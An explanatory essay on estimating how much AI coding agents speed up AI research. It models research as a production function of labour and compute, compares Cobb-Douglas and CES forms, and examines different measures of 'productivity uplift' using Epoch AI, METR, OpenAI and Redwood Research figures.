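# Modelling AI research as labour and compute: estimating the productivity gain from automated coding

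## What goes into AI research and what comes out

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper to run or safer. Most of it today concerns large neural networks, programs that learn from data in a process called training, which runs on specialised chips in data centres. Researchers and engineers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend much of their time writing and fixing code. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs on request, now do a growing share of this work. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described how researchers increasingly leave writing tests and checking code to AI systems too.

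Faster coding should speed up research, but it is hard to say by how much. Economists and forecasters estimate this by treating research as a form of production, using a formula that relates skilled work and computing power ("compute") to improvements in AI. This simplifies what a research project involves.

### One project from idea to result

The following modest example is of a kind that came up when David Owen questioned eight researchers about their work for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). A language model uses an operation called attention to relate each word of a text to all the others, and the compute this takes grows steeply as texts get longer. A researcher suspects that a "sparse" version, which relates each word to only some of the others, would save most of that compute with little loss of quality.

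Settling on that question takes reading, conversation and judgement. The researcher then designs a test, choosing which model to modify, what to compare it with and what score would count as success. Someone then has to replace the attention routine in a large existing program, write the evaluation and debug the code. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month on different variants of sparse attention. The work up to this point uses very little compute. The modified model then trains for hours or days while someone watches for crashed machines and measurements that drift the wrong way.

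The team then interprets the results. A poor score may mean that sparse attention does not work, or only that the code contained a mistake. If the score is good, the team repeats the test on larger models, because a method can behave differently at a larger scale. Each repetition uses more compute than the last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, notes that people often call these experiments "derisking runs". The team does them before it includes the change in the big training run that produces a model for release.

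Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) lists six phases of AI R&D. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, but its entry for computer scientists is too vague to use here. The table below is based on the short descriptions of the six phases in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company's researchers use agents.

| Phase | What it covers | In the sparse-attention project | Draws mainly on |
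|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Picking the cost of attention as the problem | People's time |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Choosing the comparison and the measure of success | People's time |
| Build | Code and datasets | Rewriting the attention routine, debugging | People's time, with a little compute for tests |
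| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Training the modified model, watching for failures | Compute, with people on watch |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Telling a bad idea from a bug | People's time |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Making the case for a larger run | People's time |

The phases are divided into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are subjective. The division into tasks may remain useful for longer than the ratings, because Epoch AI split a task wherever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

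Owen's interviewees said hypotheses were quick to form but slow to implement, and all eight stressed how much time coding and debugging took. They disagreed about how much time they would save with an agent that could carry out a well-defined experiment like the sparse-attention one. One researcher thought it would automate 60% of their time, and another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

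That was in 2024, before agents could do such work reliably. OpenAI has since sorted the output of its researchers' agents by Epoch AI's categories. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. The agents are also better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's later figures that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of models after training.

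AI agents seem to be weakest at answering open-ended research questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents completed all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but the pattern matches OpenAI's data on planning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite some evidence to the contrary. In an early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

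### The inputs and the output

*Research labour* is the skilled work in all six phases, whether people or AI systems do it. It includes coding, designing experiments, interpreting results and coordinating. *Experiment compute* is the computing power used to test ideas. AI companies also need chips for the final training runs that produce the models they release, and for serving, which means running finished models for customers.

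Final training runs take up a small part of the research budget, though they get most of the public attention. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated their share of that spending at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated shares of 12.3% and 22.6% from the companies' stock-market listing documents. Excluding a single family of video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%.

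Besides experiments, the remaining spending covers generating artificial training data and training models that are never released to the public. The figures are also in dollars, and a dollar buys less calculation in an experiment than in a final run, because chips sit idle between experiments and lose time to failed jobs and debugging. Epoch AI calls its estimates of OpenAI's R&D compute quite uncertain, since they rest on projections in the press. Even so, at all three companies, a large majority of research spending on chips goes to something other than the final product.

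Coding agents complicate the division between labour and compute because they run on chips. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. This computation is used for coding and troubleshooting, so it belongs with labour, but it draws on the same limited supply of chips as experiments.

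On the output side stands *software progress*, the improvement in what a given amount of compute can achieve. Suppose the sparse-attention model reaches the old model's scores with half the training compute. The efficiency gain is then a factor of two. Researchers multiply such gains by the compute actually used to get *effective compute*:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A training run with the new method performs as well as a run twice its size with the old one. Epoch AI's best guess, given in a newsletter essay, is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Published estimates for the first and largest stage of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. "Software" here includes data as well as algorithms, and better data may account for most of the gain.

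Overall AI progress therefore comes from software progress and larger training runs. These two sources are less separate than the equation implies, because some innovations help more in larger runs. In one comparison in the Epoch AI essay, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older type of network at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and a 26-fold advantage at thirty times that amount. If much of software progress is of this kind, part of the progress that seems to come from research actually comes from greater computing power, and adding researchers alone would not reproduce it.

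Companies differ in what they count as inputs and outputs. A second OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists lines of code changed and experiments run among its outputs, along with an index of model capabilities. But in the models of research, code and experiments are intermediate goods. A company could double both and learn nothing new, which is why OpenAI warned in its September post that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret.

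### Why forecasters keep labour and compute apart

Labour and compute now grow by different means. A company that wants more human researchers has to recruit and train them, but it can start another thousand copies of an agent in minutes if it has chips to run them on. Adding chips requires factories, data centres and electricity. At OpenAI, agents in the research organisation still ran for fewer total hours than people worked before June 2026. By mid-August the ratio was 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so it had at least tripled in under three months. Epoch AI puts the company's spending commitment on compute for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the figure for 2025, so that spending is taking a year to triple. The comparison exaggerates the growth in useful labour, because an hour of agent time is not worth an hour of a skilled person's time, but the difference in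 speed is still large.

Separating the inputs also matters for working out what caused a change in output. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose along with the use of agents and reached a record in August 2026, but the company's available compute also grew substantially over the same period. Without a model that weights each input separately, nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to the agents.

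Coding could become ten times faster without research becoming ten times faster, because speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part took. This is known as Amdahl's law. If coding fills half of a researcher's week and becomes ten times faster, a week's work takes 55% of a week, so the researcher works 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double the researcher's speed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the law to AI research as a whole, where making some parts even a hundred times faster might barely speed up research overall. Experiments add further delay, because a training run that needs three days of chip time still needs three days however quickly someone wrote the code.

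An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers had substantial unmet demand for compute. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and in the following week the number of chips allocated to one type of training on those models fell by 59%. Within the same week, about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

However, automated coding can also help researchers get more from each unit of compute. An agent that notices a failing run at night saves the chip time the run would have wasted until morning. Agents can also write careful code that nobody had time to write, which can reduce the compute an experiment needs, and they can make it practical to run some informative experiments that teams skipped because they took too long to program. OpenAI reports a small sign of the first effect. Several of its teams that held office hours to help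 colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them. The simple estimate from Amdahl's law, which treats the other parts of the process as fixed, could therefore be too low.

### Where the framework comes from

The practice of modelling research with a formula comes from growth economics. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, researchers produce new ideas by building on existing ones, and a larger research workforce means permanently faster growth. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had multiplied over the decades while growth had not sped up. In his version, steady growth requires ever more research effort because progress becomes harder to sustain as knowledge accumulates.

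Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, added equipment to this picture and applied it to AI. They collected the compute costs and results of 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021, estimated the skill of the teams behind them, and estimated how much each input contributed. They concluded that deep-learning research would devote roughly five times as large a share of its spending to capital as American science and engineering does. This mattered because investment can expand the stock of computers quickly, while the number of scientists grows with the population. They calculated that productivity growth could run at 1.7 to 2 times its historical average if the rest of American research came to resemble deep learning, though that is a long way to extrapolate from two tasks in computer vision.

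Today's models reverse this reasoning, because AI has made labour the input that can multiply fastest. In Tom Davidson's 2023 report on a "compute-centric" view of AI takeoff, growing effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of tasks, including improving software and chips, and those improvements raise effective compute again. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it.

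Work from 2025 onwards examines more closely what could slow the loop. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the Jones of 1995, models the gain as depending on the share of research tasks AI can perform, how well it performs them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. A small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of the research budget, so if machines take 20% of spending, a 10% improvement makes progress about 2% faster. Jones's "machines" include AI along with microscopes and particle accelerators. That category is too broad for AI research because it groups coding agents, which replace the researcher's work, with experiment compute, which the researcher waits for.

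Forecasts specific to AI research separate coding from the rest of the research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI surpasses human coders first and automates the rest of research later. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether AI systems that improve their own software could make progress accelerate. Against such accounts, Chan and colleagues cite papers on compute bottlenecks by Erdil and Barnett, by Whitfill and Wu, and by Ho. In a compute bottleneck, more labour adds little because researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Much of the disagreement is about how far plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute.

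## Combining labour and compute in one formula

A *production function* is a formula that calculates an output from the amounts of its inputs, such as a farm's harvest from its land and workers. In AI research, the inputs are research labour and experiment compute, and the output is the pace of software progress. Setting today's labour, compute and pace to 1 makes it easy to compare a changed situation with the present. Labour of 10 then means ten times as much skilled work as today, and a pace of 3 means software progress is three times as fast. When the extra labour comes from AI and experiment compute stays fixed, this multiple of today's pace is called the *research speed-up*.

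Labour can replace some of the compute used in AI research, but not all of it. A researcher with time to think can often design a smaller experiment that settles the same question, but someone still has to train a model and look at the result. The simplest formula, adding the two inputs together, would let a company with enough researchers do without chips. Taking the smaller of the two would make every extra researcher useless as soon as chips ran short. Economists have two standard formulas for cases between these extremes. In the versions used here, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of research.

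### The Cobb-Douglas form

The older formula carries the names of Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who fitted it to American manufacturing in the 1920s:

research speed = labour<sup>a</sup> × compute<sup>1−a</sup>

The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much labour matters. If *a* is 0.5, doubling labour alone makes research about 1.41 times as fast, which is the square root of 2. From any starting point, 1% more labour adds about 0.5% to the pace.

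The strong assumption is that this holds from any starting point. With *a* at 0.5, a company that already has a thousand times today's labour still gains 0.5% from the next 1%, even if it has added no chips. Each extra unit of labour adds less than the one before, but it always adds something, and there is no limit to how fast research can go. The company could also keep up today's pace on a hundredth of the chips if it had a hundred times the labour.

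Besiroglu and colleagues used this form in their growth model, but they noted that investing more in people might be better if compute were a poorer substitute for scientists than they assumed.

### Reading the exponents from a company's accounts

Nobody can observe *a* directly, but a company's spending provides some evidence about it. According to The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. At those levels, 1% more labour would have cost $7 million and 1% more compute $10 million. A company that maximises the research it gets for its money will shift spending between labour and compute until an extra dollar on either adds the same amount of research. At that point, the $10 million of compute must add 10/7 times as much research as the $7 million of labour.

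Under Cobb-Douglas, those two additions are in the ratio of the exponents. So (1−*a*)/*a* = 10/7, and the exponents are *a* = 7/17, or about 0.41, for labour and about 0.59 for compute. These are also the two inputs' shares of the $1,700 million total. In general, for a firm that minimises its costs, each Cobb-Douglas exponent equals that input's share of spending.

The result depends heavily on which compute one counts. The $1,000 million is an accounting figure that spreads the cost of research compute over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which would put the cost incurred in 2024 at $2 billion. OpenAI also reported $3 billion of "training" compute. Because outsiders don't know how the company separates the two categories, Epoch AI adds them to get its $5 billion total for R&D compute. The table below shows labour's share under each choice, along with Epoch AI's figures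 for three other companies in 2025.

| Company and period | Compute counted | Compute | Staff | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research compute, as accounted | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 41% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research compute, as incurred | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | All R&D compute | $5.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 12% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | All R&D compute | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
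| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | All R&D compute | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | All R&D compute | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At most 41% |

The Anthropic row gives only an upper limit, because the $2.9 billion includes every cost other than compute. It is also based on projections that the press reported in December 2025. The figures for the two Chinese companies are more reliable because they come from stock-market filings, but they cover all staff, including those who do no research.

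Anthropic's filing of October 2026 shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, with revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). All other expenses, including salaries and marketing, therefore came to about $8.0 billion. The compute figure includes the chips that serve customers, so the two sums are a poor guide to the balance of labour and compute in research. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the same half-year, after removing pay in shares and some other items. Those items must add up to about $2.3 billion, which suggests how much a salary figure can leave out.

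These shares also may not equal the exponent. A company that cannot get all the chips it wants at the going price will spend less on compute than compute's value to research would justify, so its accounts will understate compute's exponent. OpenAI's quick reuse of the chips freed in August 2026 is consistent with such a shortage. Coding agents cause the opposite error, because the accounts probably record the chips they run on as compute instead of labour.

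Cobb-Douglas also implies that labour's share of research spending stays the same however cheap chips become, which could be tested against company accounts. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If its spending on research compute grew at a similar rate, its research payroll should have grown just as fast.

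### The CES form and its ceiling

The second formula allows the shares to change. Its name, *constant elasticity of substitution* or CES, refers to a number written σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If the company responds by using 1% more compute per researcher, σ is 1 and its spending shares do not change. If it uses only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5 and compute's share of spending falls. Inputs with σ below 1 are *complements*, and inputs with σ above 1 are *substitutes*. The formula is

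research speed = [*a* × labour<sup>ρ</sup> + (1−*a*) × compute<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here the weight *a* equals labour's share of spending at today's mix of inputs, but not necessarily at any other mix. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula is undefined, but it approaches Cobb-Douglas as ρ approaches 0. ρ is negative when labour and compute are complements. The CES form assumes that σ is the same for every mix of labour and compute, from today's to one with a million times the labour.

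To see what ρ does, take equal weights, hold compute at 1, set ρ to −0.2 (so σ is about 0.83) and multiply labour by 10. Ten to the power −0.2 is 0.63. The average of 0.63 and compute's 1 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives 2.8. Cobb-Douglas gives the square root of 10, or 3.2. The same steps produce the rest of this table:

| Labour multiplied by | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
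|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The ceilings in the last row follow from the negative exponent. A negative power of a number shrinks as the number grows: a million to the power −0.2 is only 0.06. As labour grows without limit, its term in the formula shrinks to nothing and leaves

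ceiling = (1−*a*)<sup>1/ρ</sup> × compute

With equal weights and compute at 1, this ceiling is 0.5<sup>1/ρ</sup>. For ρ = −0.2 it is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, and for ρ = −0.4 it is 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7. Doubling compute would double either ceiling. With ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, and multiplying labour by 10 gives 1.8. Amdahl's law gave the same two numbers for a researcher who spends half the week coding.

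In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson explains that if ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however intelligent and fast, could make software progress on today's chips only about 30 times faster. He finds ceilings below 10 times implausible and thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. Whitfill and Wu found in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the sign of ρ in direct estimates for AI companies depends on how one measures compute, so these estimates do not settle its value.

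The question is hard to settle with data because, according to Forethought, economists often estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Over that range, shown in the first row of the table, the three columns differ by about 2%, which errors in the data could easily hide. Over a millionfold range they differ by a factor of almost 180. A forecast that uses an estimate of ρ to calculate a ceiling relies on the shape of the CES curve far from any observation. Economists chose that shape for its convenient mathematics, as Davidson points out, and nobody has tested it at such extremes.

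Davidson also concludes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 lead to much the same predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold is too high, because at a thousandfold Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) already gives about three times the research speed that ρ = −0.2 gives, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone planning for it.

The weights also deserve more attention, because the ceiling is very sensitive to them. Davidson sets them equal and treats them as less important. With ρ at −0.2, equal weights give a ceiling of 32. The ceiling falls to 14 with a weight of 0.59 on compute, as in the first reading of OpenAI's accounts, and to about 6 with a weight of 0.7. With a weight of 0.3, it rises to about 410.

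### From researcher speed to overall progress

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain among staff who used its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt doubted the figure and worked out what it would imply, using a conversion that many readers can do on a calculator.

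The labour input in this conversion is the *researcher speed-up*: how many times faster staff without AI would have to work, at everything they do, to match what they achieve with it. Greenblatt starts from the idea that if staff worked *X* times faster and also had *X* times the experiment compute, research would go *X* times faster. This is why the exponents have to add up to 1. Thinking the truth closer to Cobb-Douglas than to CES with a ceiling, Greenblatt proposes

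research speed-up = researcher speed-up<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>

With compute fixed, a researcher speed-up of 4 gives a research speed-up of about 2.15. Faster researchers do not directly make training runs grow any faster, however. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so

overall speed-up = 2/3 × research speed-up + 1/3

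For a researcher speed-up of 4, this comes to about 1.75.

Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is two thirds of progress, measured in factors of ten, then larger training runs supply the other third, which is half a factor of ten, or growth of about 3.2-fold a year. Together they make one and a half factors of ten. If software progress ran 2.15 times as fast for a year while training runs grew as before, the total would be 2.65 factors of ten, about 1.75 times the original.

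The overall pace doubles when the research speed-up reaches 2.5, because two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. This requires a researcher speed-up of 2.5<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or about 5.3.

All of this describes the pace of research at one moment. Greenblatt leaves out diminishing returns, where each further improvement takes more effort than the last, so a research speed-up of 2.15 does not mean that a company will be 2.15 times as far along after several years. The conversion also does not account for a smaller difference, between having more chips in parallel and having faster ones.

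The exponents are a judgement, as Greenblatt acknowledges. He also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible". The next table adds these values and the 0.41 from OpenAI's accounts.

| Exponent on labour | Overall speed-up if researchers are 1.5 times as fast | Research speed-up if they are 4 times as fast | Overall speed-up if they are 4 times as fast | Researcher speed-up needed to double overall progress |
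|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.41 | 1.12 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 9.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.17 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.22 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

For a researcher speed-up of 1.5, the overall gain is modest whichever exponent one picks. At a speed-up of 4, progress is anywhere from a third faster to more than twice as fast, depending on the exponent. The last column is the most sensitive to the exponent, because small changes in it compound when one solves the formula backwards.

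Greenblatt's 0.55 is higher than any labour share in the accounts. Part of the gap could arise because the accounts count agents' chips as compute when they should count as labour. Another part could arise because adding staff is different from making existing staff faster. Payroll reflects what a company will pay for additional people, who have to coordinate and sometimes duplicate each other's work. Greenblatt regards multiplying the workforce as much less useful than multiplying everyone's speed by the same factor. If so, the exponent on speed should be higher than the share of spending that goes to staff. Neither argument shows that 0.55 is right, but they make it less surprising that it is above 0.41.

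For researcher speed-ups of around 4, the choice between Cobb-Douglas and CES matters less than the exponent. At a researcher speed-up of 4, Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of 0.55 gives a research speed-up of 2.14. CES with the same weight on labour gives 2.04 if ρ is −0.2 and 1.95 if ρ is −0.4. Moving the Cobb-Douglas exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the research speed-up by more than five times as much as either switch to CES. The choice of formula matters more at larger speed-ups. At a researcher speed-up of 30, Cobb-Douglas gives 6.5 and CES with ρ = −0.2 gives 4.9. Greenblatt offers the Cobb-Douglas formula only for changes smaller than about thirtyfold.

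The overall speed-up also depends on the split between algorithms and training runs. If algorithms supply half of progress instead of two thirds, a researcher speed-up of 4 gives an overall speed-up of 1.57, and doubling the pace of progress requires a researcher speed-up of 7.4.

Anthropic wrote that a doubling would require an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40, which is far from Greenblatt's estimate. (Greenblatt's understanding is that the AI Futures Project's model would need about 8.) These formulas can produce 40 in two simple ways. Under Cobb-Douglas, labour's exponent would have to be about 0.25, slightly below the range Greenblatt considers plausible but close to the staff shares at MiniMax and Z.ai. Alternatively, with labour's weight left at 0.55, ρ would have to be about −0.8, which would cap research at 2.7 times today's pace. Anthropic did not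 publish the model behind its estimate. The "uplift" its staff reported may also never have been a researcher speed-up in Greenblatt's sense, in which case 4 and 40 are the wrong numbers to put into the formula.

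## What it means to say that AI makes researchers faster

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold "productivity uplift" in a survey, but the company did not publish the question they were asked. The phrase could refer to several quantities, some of which are several times larger than others for the same team in the same week.

The simplest meaning is the *coding speed-up*, which is how many times faster someone finishes a given piece of coding with AI than without it. An experimenter can measure it by fixing the task and timing people both ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, came close to this in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned each an older or a newer Anthropic model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with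 the older one achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had AI, so the pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research defines three broader measures, two of them through hypothetical trades. *Serial labour acceleration* is his name for the researcher speed-up. A company gives up AI assistance, or keeps only what existed in 2020, and in exchange its staff work *X* times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The acceleration is the *X* at which the company would be indifferent to the trade. For *parallel labour acceleration*, the company gives up AI in exchange for *X* times as many people, with the same range of skills and the same knowledge of the company as its present staff. *Current-work acceleration* is how many times longer last week's work would have taken if the staff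 had done exactly the same things without AI.

Companies also report the share of work that AI does, usually as a percentage of lines of code. This share does not measure how much faster people work, though it is easily mistaken for that. If AI writes 90% of the code, people write only a tenth of it, but it does not follow that they are ten times as productive.

### One team's week

In a hypothetical research team, AI writes 90% of the code. Half of that is code the team would not have written by hand, and meetings take as long as they did before AI.

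Before AI, each researcher on this team spent 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and wrote 1,000 lines. Now each produces 2,000 lines. Half of them are core code, the kind the team always wrote, and the researcher still types 200 of those lines by hand. The other half are extras such as interactive dashboards for browsing results. These use web languages that the team knows poorly and would write slowly. The invented hours are as follows:

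| Part of one researcher's week | Hours with AI | Hours the same work would take without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings, reading, design, analysis | 20 | 20 |
| Core code, 1,000 lines | 10 | 20 |
| Extra code, 1,000 lines | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 140 |

The coding speed-up is 2 for core code, 10 for the extras and 6 for all the code together, so the measured speed-up depends largely on which task is timed. Current-work acceleration is 140 divided by 40, or 3.5. The old week's work, without the extras, now takes 30 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.33.

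Greenblatt's two bargains depend on what the work is worth, so timing the work cannot settle them. Suppose the team's manager thinks the extras are as useful as another 20 hours of ordinary work without AI. A 40-hour week with AI is then worth 60 hours without it, and staff without AI would have to work 1.5 times as fast to match it. They would not have to build the dashboards, since they could use the extra speed for whatever they found most useful.

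Estimating parallel labour acceleration also requires judging how much less extra people help than extra speed. If AI makes everyone 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the team would have the same effect, then parallel labour acceleration is 2.

| Measure | Result for this team |
|---|---|
| Speed on the old week's work | 1.33 |
| Serial labour acceleration (researcher speed-up) | 1.5 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 2 |
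| Coding speed-up, core code | 2 |
| Current-work acceleration | 3.5 |
| Coding speed-up, extra code | 10 |
| Share of code written by AI | 90%, easily misread as a speed-up of 10 |

A commenter on the Redwood Research post objected that even the serial bargain is an imperfect comparison. People who worked faster without AI would still find code slow to write relative to their other tasks, so they would write less of it than people with AI do. This makes the bargain harder to picture, but the bargain compares the value of two weeks, which can contain different work.

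How quickly a project finishes is also a separate matter. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, ran an exercise in which three colleagues pretended to have AI that could complete tasks taking humans about 200 hours. Most participants thought they would get three to five times as much done as with the AI of February 2026. Kwa then sketched a future project that took about 42 days, even though agents worked for only about eight hours. The 42 days included ten spent waiting for access to an unreleased model and two weeks for an AI company to review the findings. Staff in that position can get more done by running several projects at once, even if each one finishes only a little sooner.

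### The bias from newly chosen tasks

If the invented team spends its time sensibly, 1.33 and 3.5 are also the lowest and highest values its researcher speed-up could take. Before AI, the team chose not to spend 100 hours on the dashboards and other extras, so they must be worth less than 100 hours of its ordinary work. With AI, it spends 10 hours on them. It could have used those 10 hours on its ordinary mix of work and produced as much as 13.3 hours used to, so the extras must be worth at least that much. Adding the old week's 40 hours to each limit and dividing by 40 gives 1.33 and 3.5.

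METR (2026) puts this as a general rule:

speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

"Old tasks" are what people would do in a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" are what they choose to do once they have it. The rule is a result about the cost of living that the economist A. A. Konüs published in 1924. When some goods become cheaper, shoppers buy more of them. Pricing only the old basket of goods underestimates how much shoppers gain, because it misses the benefit of switching to the cheaper goods. Pricing the new basket at the old prices overestimates the gain, because it counts savings on things the shoppers would never have bought at those prices.

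METR's example is an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The engineer still spends half the day on each, but now finishes four code changes instead of 0.8. The original day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.67. The new day's work would take 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3. If the day's value is the square root of documents times code changes, that value rises by a factor of 2.24. When AI only halves the time for a code change, the lowest and highest of these three measures are 1.33 and 1.5. The choice of measure therefore matters little when AI helps moderately, but a great deal when it makes some tasks very quick.

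Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares the time savings from AI to selling a Cadillac, a luxury car, for the price of a Toyota. Buyers who switch get a better car, but they gain less than the old difference in price, because they had been unwilling to pay it. Tom Cunningham and colleagues at METR call a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time saved suggests. In one of Cunningham's examples, he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. Measured by time saved, he appears to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he would not have spent eight hours on those reviews.

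*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that the overstatement has no upper limit. If the invented team's extras would have taken 1,000 hours by hand instead of 100, its current-work acceleration would be 26, but the team would be no better off. One of the two authors started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him.

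Timing only the old tasks, by contrast, can understate the gain because it leaves out valuable new work, such as an informative experiment that was too laborious to code by hand. METR met a related problem in a trial where developers submitted tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

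Some estimates combine old and new tasks. Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks people bring to it would take without AI. In METR's summary, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of the work in the American economy, and it cuts the time by 80%, for an overall gain of about 17%. The 11% describes jobs as they were before AI, so by the rule 17% would be too low, but METR suspects it is too high. The 80% comes from particular requests, such as translating a pasted paragraph, and people are most likely to bring Claude the requests it handles quickly. The rest of a translator's work may speed up much less.

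The rule assumes that people know how much AI helps them and spend their time where it is most useful. METR lists several reasons to doubt this, including that people act on the gains they perceive and may use AI partly to learn how to use it. If the hypothetical team builds dashboards for fun, the dashboards may not be worth 13.3 hours of ordinary work, and the true gain could be below 1.33.

### Asking about value instead of speed

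In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) tried to get around the bias by asking about value and speed separately. The value questions included how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. These two questions are close to the serial and parallel measures for a single person. The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for the value questions.

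METR expected higher numbers for copies than for months, because several people cannot divide work perfectly, but the answers did not clearly show this difference. Respondents may have been giving a general impression of how much AI helps, regardless of how the question was worded.

METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys overestimate the gain because they think of the tasks they now do with AI. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55. That is compatible with a reported uplift of 4 if staff were reporting current-work acceleration. The invented team's two figures, 1.5 and 3.5, differ by about as much.

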